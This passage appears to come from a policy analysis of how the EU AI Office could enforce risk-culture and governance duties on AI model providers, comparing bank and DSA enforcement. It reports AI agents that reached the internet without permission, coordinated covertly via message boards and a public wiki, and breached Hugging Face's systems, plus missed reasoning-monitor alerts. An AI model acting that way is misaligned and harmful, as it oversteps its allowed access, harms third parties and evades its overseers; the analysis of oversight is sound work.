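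Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that some current and former employees of AI companies had publicly voiced concerns about uncontrolled AI. Staff may criticise their employer openly because they do not fear retaliation, or because nobody listened to them internally. The AI Office could ask them whether they tried an internal channel first and what happened when they did.

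### Complaints and alerts from outside

Companies that build products on a general-purpose model have a right to complain to the AI Office under Article 89 if they believe the model's provider has infringed the Act. The complaint must describe the facts, name the provisions of the Act that the company thinks the provider broke, and explain why it thinks so. A complaint that cites only Measure 8.3 would be incomplete.

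A company that builds on a provider's model can see how the provider responds to warnings, though not how it makes decisions. Suppose a start-up that runs a chemistry tutor discovers that the underlying model gives dangerous instructions, reports the problem three times and receives three automatic replies. That correspondence would show that this warning did not reach anyone who acted on it. It would not show whether the provider treats warnings from its own engineers the same way. Start-ups may also be reluctant to complain about a provider they depend on.

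Article 90 allows the Scientific Panel to send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it suspects that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk" at EU level or meets the criteria for a model with systemic risk. The Commission can then use its powers to assess the matter. According to Uuk, the panel now has a chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, and a vice-chair, Nicolas Moës. The panel does not appear to have issued an alert.

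The panel's alerts must concern a concrete risk from a particular model, so it could not send one about poor risk culture alone. It could send an alert about a dangerous capability and add that the provider's Model Report had rated the risk as low. The AI Office would then want to know whether the provider had missed the capability or ignored it. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information from a provider if the panel needs it for its work.

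Independent researchers have no formal role under these articles, but in 2026 they reported activity by AI agents that the AI Office might otherwise have missed. Four cybersecurity experts documented how agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's had used DseWiki, a German site for software developers, as a noticeboard between 11 May and 2 July. They counted 14,666 edits by 3,103 agents, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). Other researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, a registry of software packages, in May. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that the company could not confirm any attempt to exploit security flaws.

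Findings like these can show that a company's monitoring missed something, or that it knew and said nothing. They cannot show which.

### Serious incident reports

Incident reports are the only kind of evidence that a company must give the AI Office after something has gone wrong. The Commission has published a template for these reports, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*.

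The Code's recitals state that reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission takes the same position on its template. This is sensible, because a company that expected every report to be used against it would report as little as possible. But the rule does not prevent the AI Office from using the facts in a report to decide what to ask next.

The most useful part of an incident report is the root cause analysis, in which the company explains why the incident happened. Under the Code, this analysis focuses on the model: the outputs that led to the incident, the factors that produced them, and any mitigations that failed. A company can therefore give a complete answer in purely technical terms. For example, it can write that an agent exploited an unknown flaw in some software and leave out that an employee had warned about that software a month earlier.

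Aviation accident investigators use the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, which sorts the causes of an accident into four levels: unsafe acts, the conditions that made them more likely, unsafe supervision, and organisational influences. An investigator who finds that a pilot made a mistake then asks who scheduled the shift, who supervised the pilot, and what the airline rewarded. If the AI Office asked for an analysis at all four levels, incident reports would contain much more about culture.

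The Code also expects companies to prepare for incidents. According to its recitals, relevant information is often dispersed and may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of an incident. A company's inability to reconstruct who knew what is therefore evidence of weak processes, even if the missing records would have been harmless.

What a company chooses to report may also be evidence of its risk culture. Euractiv reported in September that OpenAI had filed no formal incident report on RubyGems. It also reported that OpenAI had not notified the AI Office about DseWiki. But in an article about the DseWiki case, ABC Color quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirming on 7 September that the Commission had received an incident report from OpenAI. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. He may have meant the earlier report on Hugging Face, or OpenAI may have reported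 DseWiki late, but the public accounts do not show which.

Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly. This is weak evidence of a poor culture, because the law is unclear. The Act defines a serious incident by the harm an AI *system* causes, such as a death, serious damage to property or disruption of critical infrastructure, but Article 55 applies the term to models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A careful company could take the narrow view on legal advice. It would be more troubling if engineers had urged the company to report an incident and managers had refused for fear of bad publicity.

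### What the Hugging Face incident could show

The Commission confirmed on 23 July 2026 that OpenAI had notified it of the Hugging Face incident, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene "buena colaboración" con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI had linked the attack to its agents three days earlier, on 20 July. The Code requires signatories to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, so the notification seems to have been on time.

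The notification itself is not public, but OpenAI published its own account on 26 August, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Together with a summary of the technical report in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), it shows what staff knew and when:

- **Late May:** An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission.
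- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to agents using the message board and decided that the evaluation did not need to stop.
- **5 July:** After an outage, OpenAI opened a security incident. It removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the affected software, then resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. The leaders in charge of the response were not aware of the message board or what it meant.
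- **11 to 13 July:** Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems.
- **19 July:** Another alert led OpenAI to investigate, and it began stopping the evaluation.

OpenAI concludes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", with the benefit of hindsight.

This timeline does not prove a poor risk culture. Nothing in it suggests that anyone was afraid to raise a concern, or that a manager suppressed one to meet a deadline. Staff noticed the problem in May and investigated the alert in June. They may have misjudged behaviour that nobody had seen on this scale before, and it is much easier to recognise which warnings mattered in hindsight.

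The incident can also be read less favourably, because what one team knew in May had not reached the people who needed it in July, and testing continued after each warning. OpenAI itself writes that weaknesses in how it responded to and escalated early warning signs contributed to the incident. It has since introduced clearer rules on when to escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve restarting it. This suggests that the earlier rules were not clear enough. Unclear authority to stop a test is a problem under Measure 8.1, on responsibilities, and a lack of important information among leaders may indicate a problem under Measure 8.2. Neither problem necessarily means that the culture was unhealthy.

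To find out, the AI Office would need to know the reasons for the two early decisions. Did the team that saw the message board in May report it, and to whom? What did the on-call staff write down on 27 June, and could they have stopped the evaluation on their own authority? Did anyone mention a launch date? The case for a culture problem would be much stronger if the records show that staff believed a stop would anger their managers, and would largely disappear if they show an honest technical misjudgement.

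OpenAI had tools that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but did not run them on these evaluations. It estimates that the current version of these tools would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Whether this omission is evidence of an unhealthy risk culture also depends on the reason for it. Engineers might never have thought of monitoring a test environment, or they might have asked for it and been told that the computing power was needed elsewhere.

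Some of OpenAI's conduct afterwards is also favourable evidence. It published embarrassing details, let outside organisations investigate, and paused some of its training at what it describes as significant cost. Responders must now pause the relevant activity after the most severe alerts unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, and the AI Office can check later whether they follow this rule. But OpenAI has faced further questions from the Commission and, as Axios reported, an investigation by the Alabama attorney general. This scrutiny gives it a strong reason to behave well for a while, so its response to the next ambiguous alert, when fewer people are watching, will be better evidence.

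It is unclear how much of this the Commission can use against OpenAI, because an internal research model drove most of the attack and the Act contains an exclusion for research. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* nevertheless cites people familiar with the Commission's plans as saying that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. On that theory, the missed warnings in May and June would be central to the case, even if the Commission never mentioned "culture".

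## How does a suspicion become an order or a fine?

Suppose the AI Office learns from its request about Model X that the company took an engineer off the project after she warned that a test for dangerous biological capabilities was too easy, and then released the model in October 2026 without repeating the test.

The Commission can now use Article 93 of the AI Act to get the company to change something, Article 101 to fine it for what it has already done, or both. The Act does not require it to try one before the other.

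### Structured dialogue and binding commitments

The Commission would probably start by talking to the company. Before requesting any measures, the AI Office may open a "structured dialogue", which, unlike a technical compliance dialogue, can end in a legal decision. According to the European Commission's official text of *Article 93*, a company whose model poses systemic risk can offer commitments to take mitigation measures. The Commission may then make those commitments binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action.

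In the Model X case, the company could offer to repeat the test within a month and restrict the model's answers on biology until then. It could also offer to appoint a Chief Risk Officer from outside the research and product teams, give that officer the power to delay releases, and answer every staff concern about systemic risk in writing.

Article 93 covers only commitments to mitigate a systemic risk, and a new executive post may not count as mitigation. But a company that offered to create the post is unlikely to challenge the commitment. In *Alrosa* (2010), a competition case, the Court of Justice accepted that companies may offer commitments that go beyond what the Commission could have imposed on them. If the same reasoning applies to the AI Act, binding commitments are the most promising way to change how a company is run.

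Binding commitments would have to be specific. A commitment to answer staff concerns within ten working days, for example, would be much easier to check than one to "promote a healthy risk culture", which would be as hard to enforce as Measure 8.3 of the Code.

It is also unclear what happens if the company breaks its commitments. Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with "a measure requested under Article 93", but a commitment the company volunteered may not count as a measure the Commission requested. The clearest consequence is that the Commission can reopen the case and pursue the original infringement.

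### Could the Commission order a company to appoint a risk officer?

If the company offers nothing, the Commission can request three kinds of measures under Article 93(1):

- appropriate measures to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which contain the basic duties of model providers and the duty to appoint an EU representative;
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation under Article 92 has given rise to "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk at EU level;
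- restricting the model's availability on the market, withdrawing it or recalling it.

Although the article uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a company that does not comply, so these requests work much like orders.

The first item does not mention Article 55, so the Commission can use it to make a company publish a better summary of its training data, but apparently not to make the company assess systemic risks properly. This may be a drafting mistake, or the legislators may have thought the second item was enough for systemic risk.

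The second item depends on an evaluation of the model. If the evaluators find nothing alarming in Model X, the Commission cannot use this item, even if the company treated its engineer badly. If they find that the model helps people make pathogens, the obvious mitigation measures are technical, such as better filters or restricted access. An independent risk officer would make future mistakes less likely but would do little about the model already on the market.

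The Commission could still cite Recital 114, which mentions governance processes. The company would reply that a permanent change to its management is not "necessary and appropriate" when a filter would solve the problem. The Commission could more easily defend a request to repeat the test and have someone outside the research department approve the result, because that request concerns a specific risk from a specific model.

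The third item has no such condition. Lucilla Sioli, director of the AI Office, told members of the European Parliament that the Commission may restrict a model's availability "in extreme cases", according to Agence Europe's *MEPs warn that EU rules are inadequate to deal with AI models*. The Commission could restrict Model X until the company has properly assessed it, and the company might reorganise its risk team to get the model back on the market sooner. But a restriction whose real purpose was to force a change of management would be vulnerable to legal challenge.

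In competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 expressly allows the Commission to order a company to end an infringement and to impose remedies on its behaviour or structure. Chapter V and Article 93 of the AI Act contain nothing similar. Under the current text, the Commission therefore probably cannot order a company to appoint an independent risk officer merely because its risk culture is poor, although it can accept the company's offer to appoint one.

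### Interim measures

A dialogue or an evaluation can take months, which may be too long if Model X could help someone make a biological weapon. Implementing Regulation 2026/1755, which sets out the procedure for such cases, entered into force on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). The Commission's enforcement powers had begun eight days earlier.

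Under Article 5 of this regulation, the European Commission can order interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. This requires a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act covers, and a "prima facie finding" of an infringement, meaning that the evidence so far points to one. An inadequate test for biological capabilities might meet these conditions. Evidence that managers discourage criticism would rarely establish urgency by itself.

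The power to order interim measures may not survive a legal challenge. CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, argued in *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026), its response to the draft implementing regulation, that the AI Act provides for interim measures only against AI systems and that an implementing regulation cannot create powers the Act lacks.

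This objection is serious because Article 101(6) tells the Commission to adopt "detailed arrangements and procedural safeguards" for proceedings that may end in a fine, and taking a model off the market is hard to describe as either. The Commission's best answer is that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, so the regulation only sets out when it may do so on preliminary evidence. The Commission kept the power to issue interim orders in the final text, and the first company to receive one will very likely ask the Court to annul it.

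### Opening proceedings and replying to the findings

The Commission must follow a separate procedure to fine the company. It may "initiate proceedings" over any conduct for which Article 101 allows a fine, and it can request information or evaluate the model before doing so. The regulation sets no deadline for finishing the procedure.

If the Commission finds no grounds for a fine, it must issue a decision closing the proceedings. If a company that builds on the model had complained, the Commission must hear from that company first. The Commission can reopen a closed case, for example if it relied on misleading information or if the model's systemic risks have changed significantly.

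Otherwise, the Commission sends the company its preliminary findings. For Model X, these would set out which tests the company ran, what the engineer wrote, who decided not to repeat the test, and why the Commission believes this infringes Article 55.

The company has at least 21 days to reply in writing. Before the deadline expires, it can ask for more time, but the Commission does not have to consider anything that arrives late. The reply may not exceed 50 pages, with at most 4,700 characters per page. Annexes do not count towards the limit if they contain only evidence and are proportionate in number and length. The regulation does not mention an oral hearing.

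Fifty pages should be enough for the company to discuss one test and one engineer. That limit would be tight if the Commission alleged that managers had ignored warnings for several years, because the company would want to explain each decision and describe the releases it had delayed. It could put the surveys and minutes in annexes, but its arguments about them would have to fit within the fifty pages.

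The company can ask to see the Commission's file once it has received the findings. It gets every document mentioned in the findings, with confidential information blacked out. A limited number of outside lawyers, economists and technical experts can normally read the rest of the file without redactions, except for internal documents of the Commission and other authorities. They may not share what they read, even with the company.

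If the case began with a whistleblower, these rules could in principle let the company's outside lawyers read her whole report. But in exceptional circumstances, the Commission can withhold or redact a document if disclosure would harm the person who submitted it more than it would help the defence. The Commission would then be wise to prove the same facts with other evidence, such as the company's own messages, because a court may be reluctant to accept an allegation that the company could not examine.

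### What the industry objected to, and what changed

The Commission published a draft of the regulation on 12 March 2026 and invited comments for four weeks. The table compares the final text with the draft as described by CCIA Europe and PPC Land (2026), a digital marketing news site.

| Issue | Draft | What CCIA Europe wanted | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to reply to preliminary findings | At least 14 days | At least four weeks, and up to two months in complex cases | At least 21 days |
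| Length of the reply | 50 pages | Exceptions on request | 50 pages, no exceptions |
| Interim measures | Allowed | Remove them, or add a right to be heard and a stricter test of urgency | Allowed, with neither addition |
| Reopening a closed case | "At any time" | Only for significant new evidence | "At any time" is gone, but the list of reasons is still open-ended |
| Independent experts who evaluate a model | No formal way for providers to object | A right to object | Providers may submit reasoned observations |
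| Logs of the Commission's access to a model | Provider may have to "disable and remove" logging | Remove this power | Provider may have to disable logging |
| Objecting to disclosure of confidential information | One week | Extensions for large or complex files | One week to object |

The Commission made some concessions on timing and experts but kept nearly all of its powers. The extra week to reply helps companies, but the total time is still shorter than what CCIA Europe considered normal in competition cases.

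CCIA Europe also worried that the file might contain source code and other trade secrets, and wanted to limit access to people who need to know them. This concern makes more sense for technical evidence than for evidence about culture. Minutes in which executives dismiss a warning may embarrass a company, but would rarely help a competitor build a better model.

### When the five years begin

The Commission has five years from the conduct in question to impose a fine. If the conduct continues or recurs, the five years begin when it stops.

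The starting date of the period for Model X depends on how the Commission describes the infringement. If the infringement was releasing the model without an adequate test, the company would say the period began in October 2026. The Commission could reply that the duty to assess systemic risks is continuous, so the infringement lasts until somebody repeats the test or the company withdraws the model.

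This rule is even more useful to the Commission in a case about culture, because habits such as ignoring staff warnings can last for years. If a company did this from 2026 to 2031, the Commission could argue that it has until 2036 to impose a fine for the whole period. But it would need to identify conduct that continued, such as a practice of leaving safety reports unanswered, because two ignored warnings three years apart might be separate mistakes.

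A company therefore has good reason to record when it changes its practices. If it introduces a new procedure for staff reports on 1 March 2028 and keeps to it, the company can argue that the old practice ended that day and that the five years run until 1 March 2033.

The five-year period restarts whenever the Commission requests information or access to the model, issues an invitation to a structured dialogue, or opens proceedings. In the same example, a request on 1 February 2032 would move the deadline to 1 February 2037. However often it restarts, the period can last no more than ten years in total, here until 1 March 2038, plus any time that a challenge to the Commission's decision is before the EU courts. CCIA Europe wanted the period to pause and then resume instead of restarting, but the Commission did not accept this.

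The duties applied for a year before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, and no court has decided whether the Commission can fine a company for conduct during that year. If the conduct continued after the powers began, the Commission can mostly avoid this question, although the company could still argue that the earlier months should not increase the fine.

### What the Commission can fine, and whether the company was at fault

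The European Commission's *Article 101*, the official text of the provision on fines, contains four grounds. The Commission can fine a provider that:

- infringed the relevant provisions of the AI Act;
- failed to comply with a request for information, or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information;
- failed to comply with a measure requested under Article 93;
- failed to give access to a model for an evaluation.

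Only the first ground raises the question of whether a failure of risk culture can infringe Article 55. The second may be easier to prove. If the AI Office asked for all staff objections to the release of Model X and the company left out the engineer's warning, the Commission could fine it for an incomplete answer. The Commission would not have to show that the company's culture was unhealthy or its risk assessment inadequate.

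To impose a fine on any ground, the Commission must show that the company acted intentionally or negligently. The Act does not explain how this applies to a large organisation in which one person knew about a problem and another made the decision. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), a data protection case, the Court of Justice held that authorities can fine a company for a negligent infringement even if its management did not know about it. If the Court takes the same view of the AI Act, the company behind Model X could not escape a fine by saying that nobody had told its board about the warning. In a case about risk culture, that defence might help the Commission, because it would be evidence that warnings did not reach the board.

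Signing the Code may make negligence easier to prove. A company that promised to promote a healthy risk culture can hardly claim that it never considered how managers should treat objections. But it could argue that the promise was too vague for it to know how much the law required. That argument would be strongest if the company had asked the AI Office and received no clear answer.

### How large the fine could be

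The ceiling of 3% or €15 million depends on the provider's worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year.

| Annual turnover | 3% of turnover | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| €200 million | €6 million | €15 million |
| €500 million | €15 million | €15 million |
| €20 billion | €600 million | €600 million |

The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. This is 7.5% of turnover for the company in the first row, so small developers face a higher maximum relative to their turnover than large ones do. Christoph estimates that 3% of turnover would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

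Christoph also writes that the maximum fine is 1% of turnover or €7.5 million if a company fails to answer a request for information or denies access to its model. This is wrong, because Article 101 sets the same maximum for all four grounds. The lower figures probably come from Article 99, which applies them to misleading information given to national authorities or to the bodies that certify AI systems. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, not €200 million, so a company that relied on the lower figure might underestimate the risk of withholding a staff survey.

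These are ceilings, and most fines would presumably be much lower. The Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement, and the fine must be proportionate but large enough to deter. No formula converts these factors into an amount. An isolated failure to repeat a test would normally justify a smaller fine than a practice of removing people who ask for better tests, because the practice is graver and likely to last longer. Evidence about culture could therefore increase a fine even if the Commission relied only on the inadequate test to prove the infringement.

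When setting a fine, the Commission must also take into account commitments made under Article 93 or in a code of practice. Article 101 does not specify whether they should lower or raise the fine. The natural reading is that a company should get some reduction for signing the Code and seriously trying to follow it. It would be strange to give the same reduction to a company that signed and then ignored Measure 8.3. The Commission might even treat the broken promise as an aggravating factor, but the company would object that this punishes it for volunteering, since Meta never made the promise and so could not be fined more for breaking it. It would be safer to deny the reduction without raising the fine.

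### Periodic penalty payments

Article 101 refers to "the fine or periodic penalty payment". A periodic penalty payment is a sum a company owes for each day or week until it complies. Such payments could be useful in a governance case, because a company would owe more the longer it took to set up a reporting channel.

The Commission seems to have no power to impose periodic penalty payments on model providers. Article 101(1) of the AI Act authorises only fines, and the Act sets no rate or maximum for periodic payments under it. The Act's references to such payments are probably left over from drafting. The implementing regulation also mentions them in its rules on limitation periods, but it cannot create a penalty that the Act does not contain. By contrast, Article 76 of the DSA expressly allows periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. If a company keeps refusing to hand over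 its minutes, the Commission can fine it for the refusal and perhaps fine it again later, but cannot impose a daily payment.

### Review by the Court of Justice

A company can challenge a fine before the EU's General Court and then appeal to the Court of Justice on points of law. Under Article 101(5), the Court has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase the amount the Commission set.

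The Court would also decide whether the Commission interpreted Article 55 correctly. If the Commission fined the company behind Model X for its risk culture and lost in court, other providers could cite the judgment for years, while a win would mean that all of them had to take governance more seriously. The Commission therefore has reason to start with a case where poor governance led to a clear failure in assessing a particular risk.

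### Staff and the first proceedings

In June 2026, the AI Office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Those backgrounds are useful for evaluating models, but a case about risk culture also needs people who can read board minutes, compare witnesses' accounts and judge whether a company's explanation of a transfer is credible. The Commission could borrow people with these skills from its competition department, which has investigated companies for decades.

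Christoph reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone. The safety unit has 40 people, but the figures aren't directly comparable because other parts of the AI Office also deal with model providers. Still, the gap is large, and the Omnibus has given the Office more work on AI systems.

The Commission is hiring more staff. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reported a plan to add 53 people, partly for centralised enforcement. In August 2026, Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reported plans for 40 new positions, which may overlap with the 53. The AI Office has struggled to find suitable people, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, and at least two employees left for the UK's AI Security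 Institute in 2025. That institute started with £100 million, more than twice the AI Office's €46.5 million.

As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced any proceedings under the AI Act against a model provider. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the Commission as "investigating" OpenAI and Anthropic in October, but the Commission was gathering information, not opening proceedings that could lead to a fine. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* (2026) reports that the Commission had sent each company two requests and received their replies on 24 November.

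Bloomberg reported in December, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission was planning to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January 2027. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies. The decision is politically sensitive because President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American companies.

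Even if the Commission opens proceedings in January, a fine is probably years away. The Commission opened its first proceedings under the DSA, against the social network X, in December 2023, sent preliminary findings in July 2024 and fined the company €120 million in December 2025. At the same pace, OpenAI or Anthropic would receive a decision around the end of 2028.

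## Have other regulators acted against weak culture?

Bank supervisors have acted against weak culture. In 2018, Australia's banking regulator made Commonwealth Bank hold an extra A$1 billion in capital after an inquiry into its governance and culture. The European Central Bank (ECB) also reviews culture at the banks it supervises. By contrast, the Commission's first fine under the Digital Services Act and the leading data protection cases were based on specific failings.

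| | Euro-area banks | Commonwealth Bank | X, under the Digital Services Act | Deutsche Wohnen, data protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Robust governance; supervisors also review culture | Board must form a view of risk culture | Specific transparency duties | Measures that allow regular erasure of personal data |
| Investigation | Continuous, with inspections and visits to board meetings | Independent panel | Two years of formal proceedings | Two on-site inspections |
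| Finding | Varies by bank | Complacent, reactive and insular culture | Misleading "blue tick" and two other breaches | Company kept tenants' data it no longer needed |
| Outcome | Orders to improve, then penalties | Undertaking and extra capital | €120 million fine | €14.385 million fine, contested in court |
| What carried the decision | Usually a specific weakness in governance | Culture, after concrete failings | Concrete failings | Concrete failings |

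### Banks in the euro area

The European Union's *Directive 2013/36/EU* (2013) requires banks to have "robust governance arrangements" with clear lines of responsibility. It also requires supervisors to review each bank's "corporate culture and values", but it does not place a separate duty on the bank regarding culture.

In guidelines reproduced by Better Regulation, the European Banking Authority, an EU agency, asks supervisors to assess whether a bank has "a sound corporate and risk culture". Banks and supervisors must make every effort to follow these guidelines, and a supervisor that does not intend to must explain why.

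The ECB's *Draft guide on governance and risk culture* (2024) divides risk culture into leadership, communication and challenge, accountability, and incentives. These overlap heavily with the indicators in Measure 8.3 of the Code. The ECB also lists red flags, including:

- a few members dominate the board's discussions;
- staff are afraid to report mistakes;
- executives filter what the risk function reports;
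- rules for taking back bonuses exist only as a formality.

According to the ECB, supervisors have to assess these signs case by case, because a weakness may have causes other than risk culture.

ECB supervisors can look for such signs directly. They read board papers and minutes, interview managers, inspect premises and periodically attend board meetings as observers. They can also carry out a special review of behaviour and culture at a single bank.

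Supervisors' observations lead to binding requirements only in stages. Suppose supervisors attend a board meeting and notice that the chief executive keeps cutting off the Chief Risk Officer. They would raise this with the bank and take it into account in their annual review, which can affect how much capital the bank must hold. If nothing changed, the ECB could adopt a decision requiring the bank to strengthen its governance, for example by having the Chief Risk Officer report directly to the board's risk committee by 30 June. If the bank missed that date, the ECB could penalise it without proving anything about its culture.

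The ECB used this method on a different subject in November 2025, when it made the Spanish bank Abanca pay €187,650 for missing a deadline to assess its climate and environmental risks. The ECB does not seem to have published any penalty for poor risk culture alone.

The ECB never finalised its guide, which drew more than 1,000 comments. In *Simpler guidance, more effective supervision*, Elderson (2026), the vice-chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, announced that a report on good practices would replace it. The ECB (2026) plans to publish the report in the first quarter of 2027. Elderson also says that when a bank departs from a guide, supervisors should discuss the underlying risk and whether the bank's own arrangements are sound, and should not react to the departure in itself.

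Banks have also complained about the European Banking Authority's guidelines. The European Banking Federation's *EBF comments on the EBA guidelines on internal governance* (2025) warned that too much detail could turn guidance into "de facto binding requirements". AI developers could make the same complaint about the Code if the AI Office treated every departure from it as a breach.

The ECB can soften its guidance without losing much, because its power to order better governance comes from EU legislation. The AI Office has no such power over model providers. If it gave up on the Code's commitments on culture, it could rely only on Article 55 of the AI Act and a recital that mentions governance processes.

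### Commonwealth Bank of Australia

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA) licenses and supervises Australia's banks. Its binding standard on risk management, CPS 220, requires a bank's board to form a view of the bank's risk culture, identify any desirable changes and make sure the bank takes steps to make them.

APRA can check whether the board has formed a view of the bank's culture and what the bank did in response, even though the standard does not define a healthy culture. A board that has never discussed the subject breaks the rule, whatever the bank's culture is like. The duty is therefore much easier to enforce than a general duty to have a good culture.

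Investor Daily's *‘Reactive and complacent’ CBA enters EU* (2018) reports that APRA announced its inquiry into CBA in August 2017, after the financial intelligence agency AUSTRAC had accused the bank of breaking anti-money-laundering law. The inquiry examined whether the bank's governance, culture and accountability practices had contributed to a series of incidents, according to Promontory's *CBA RAP Sustainability Review* (2026). APRA appointed an independent three-person panel, which studied internal documents, interviewed directors and staff, and used some of the bank's past failures as case studies.

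APRA's *Prudential Inquiry into the Commonwealth Bank of Australia* concluded that continued financial success had "dulled the senses of the institution", according to a summary of the report. It described widespread complacency, a reactive approach to risk and a failure to learn from mistakes. It also found that people at the bank were too collegial, which left less room for constructive criticism and timely decisions.

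The finding about collegiality suggests that staff surveys can mislead. Employees at a friendly company may truthfully say they feel comfortable raising concerns, but rarely raise any because they do not want to embarrass a colleague. The panel could notice this because it compared what people said with how the bank had handled real problems.

Instead of fining Commonwealth Bank, APRA accepted an enforceable undertaking, a formal promise that a court can enforce, and added A$1 billion to the bank's minimum capital requirement. The bank keeps this money but has to finance more of its business with shareholders' funds, which leaves less room for lending and dividends. The add-on lowered the bank's main capital ratio by 0.27 percentage points to 9.8%, according to *Commonwealth Bank hit by A$1bn op risk add-on*, an article on the trade site Risk.net.

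The panel recommended both cultural changes and more concrete ones. MinterEllison's *Final APRA report into CBA culture released* lists stricter accountability tied to pay, more authority for the risk and compliance functions, and a habit of asking "should we" in every dealing with customers. A regulator can check the first two by reading pay rules and job descriptions, but the third is about as vague as the vaguest parts of Measure 8.3.

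The add-on was to remain in place until the bank had addressed the recommendations "to APRA's satisfaction". This gave APRA a lot of discretion, but it also gave the bank a continuing financial reason to make progress.

Removing the add-on took years. APRA approved the bank's remedial plan in June 2018 and halved the add-on to A$500 million in November 2020, according to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia (2021). The bank completed the plan in September 2021, by which time the consultancy Promontory had written 13 independent reports on its progress. APRA appears to have lifted the remaining A$500 million in 2022. In January 2026, Promontory was still reporting on whether the changes had lasted.

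APRA based its decision mainly on the bank's culture, but specific failings had prompted the inquiry and provided much of its evidence. AUSTRAC separately pursued the breaches of anti-money-laundering law and obtained a penalty of A$700 million in June 2018. The findings on culture led instead to a reform programme and a capital requirement that gave the bank a reason to complete the reforms.

APRA has since taken similar action against ANZ, another large Australian bank. In April 2025, it accepted a court enforceable undertaking and raised ANZ's add-on from A$750 million to A$1 billion, citing a "reactive risk culture", according to FX News Group's *APRA accepts Court Enforceable Undertaking from ANZ for weaknesses in risk management*. This followed an independent review of ANZ's culture and risk governance, which the bank's own board commissioned, according to FST Media's *ANZ accepts CEU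 with APRA finding root causes of risk failings unresolved*. The bank accepted all the review's recommendations.

ANZ's case is also a reason for caution about how well this approach works. APRA first required the bank to hold extra capital in 2019, and six years of holding it had not fixed the problem. It is hard to tell whether Commonwealth Bank improved because of the money, the regular independent reports or the public embarrassment.

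### The Digital Services Act

The DSA is the closest comparison in EU law. Article 34 requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess the systemic risks of their services, and Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures to mitigate them. These duties are similar to those in Article 55 of the AI Act, and the Commission enforces both laws.

However, the DSA also regulates how these companies organise themselves. Article 41 requires them to have a compliance function that is independent of their operations, has enough authority and resources, and has access to the management body. The head of compliance must be able to raise concerns with that body directly. The DSA does not mention risk culture, but if a platform silenced its compliance officer, the Commission could cite Article 41. If a model provider did the same, the Commission would have to derive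 the rule from the general duty in Article 55 of the AI Act.

According to Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, the fine on X in December 2025 was the first noncompliance decision under the DSA. It concerned three breaches:

- Anyone could buy a blue tick that made an account look verified, which misled users.
- X's public database of advertisements was not transparent or reliable enough.
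- X did not give researchers proper access to public data.

Each breach concerns a specific rule. For example, SCL's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) links the blue tick to the ban on deceptive design. An official could check for the breaches by buying a tick, searching the database and reviewing researchers' applications, without judging how X's managers treat risk.

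The Commission also gave X 60 working days to report what it would do about the blue tick and 90 working days to fix the other two problems, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*.

Christoph notes that the Commission also suspected problems with content moderation when it opened the investigation in December 2023. The fine did not cover that part, which concerned X's duty to assess and mitigate systemic risks. The Commission seems to have finished the part that was easiest to prove and kept working on the harder one.

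The general duty has still had consequences. In April 2024, the Commission opened proceedings against TikTok for launching a programme that paid users to watch videos, apparently without first assessing the risk of addiction. The Commission also threatened to suspend the programme. TikTok withdrew it and promised not to bring it back, and in August 2024 the Commission made that promise legally binding. The case took 105 days and ended without a finding that TikTok had broken the law.

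The Commission also relied on the general duty in June 2025, when it preliminarily found that the online marketplace AliExpress had underestimated the risk of illegal products while putting limited resources into its moderation systems. That criticism is close to the promise about resources in Measure 8.2, but the Commission connected the lack of resources to a visible result, illegal products on the site.

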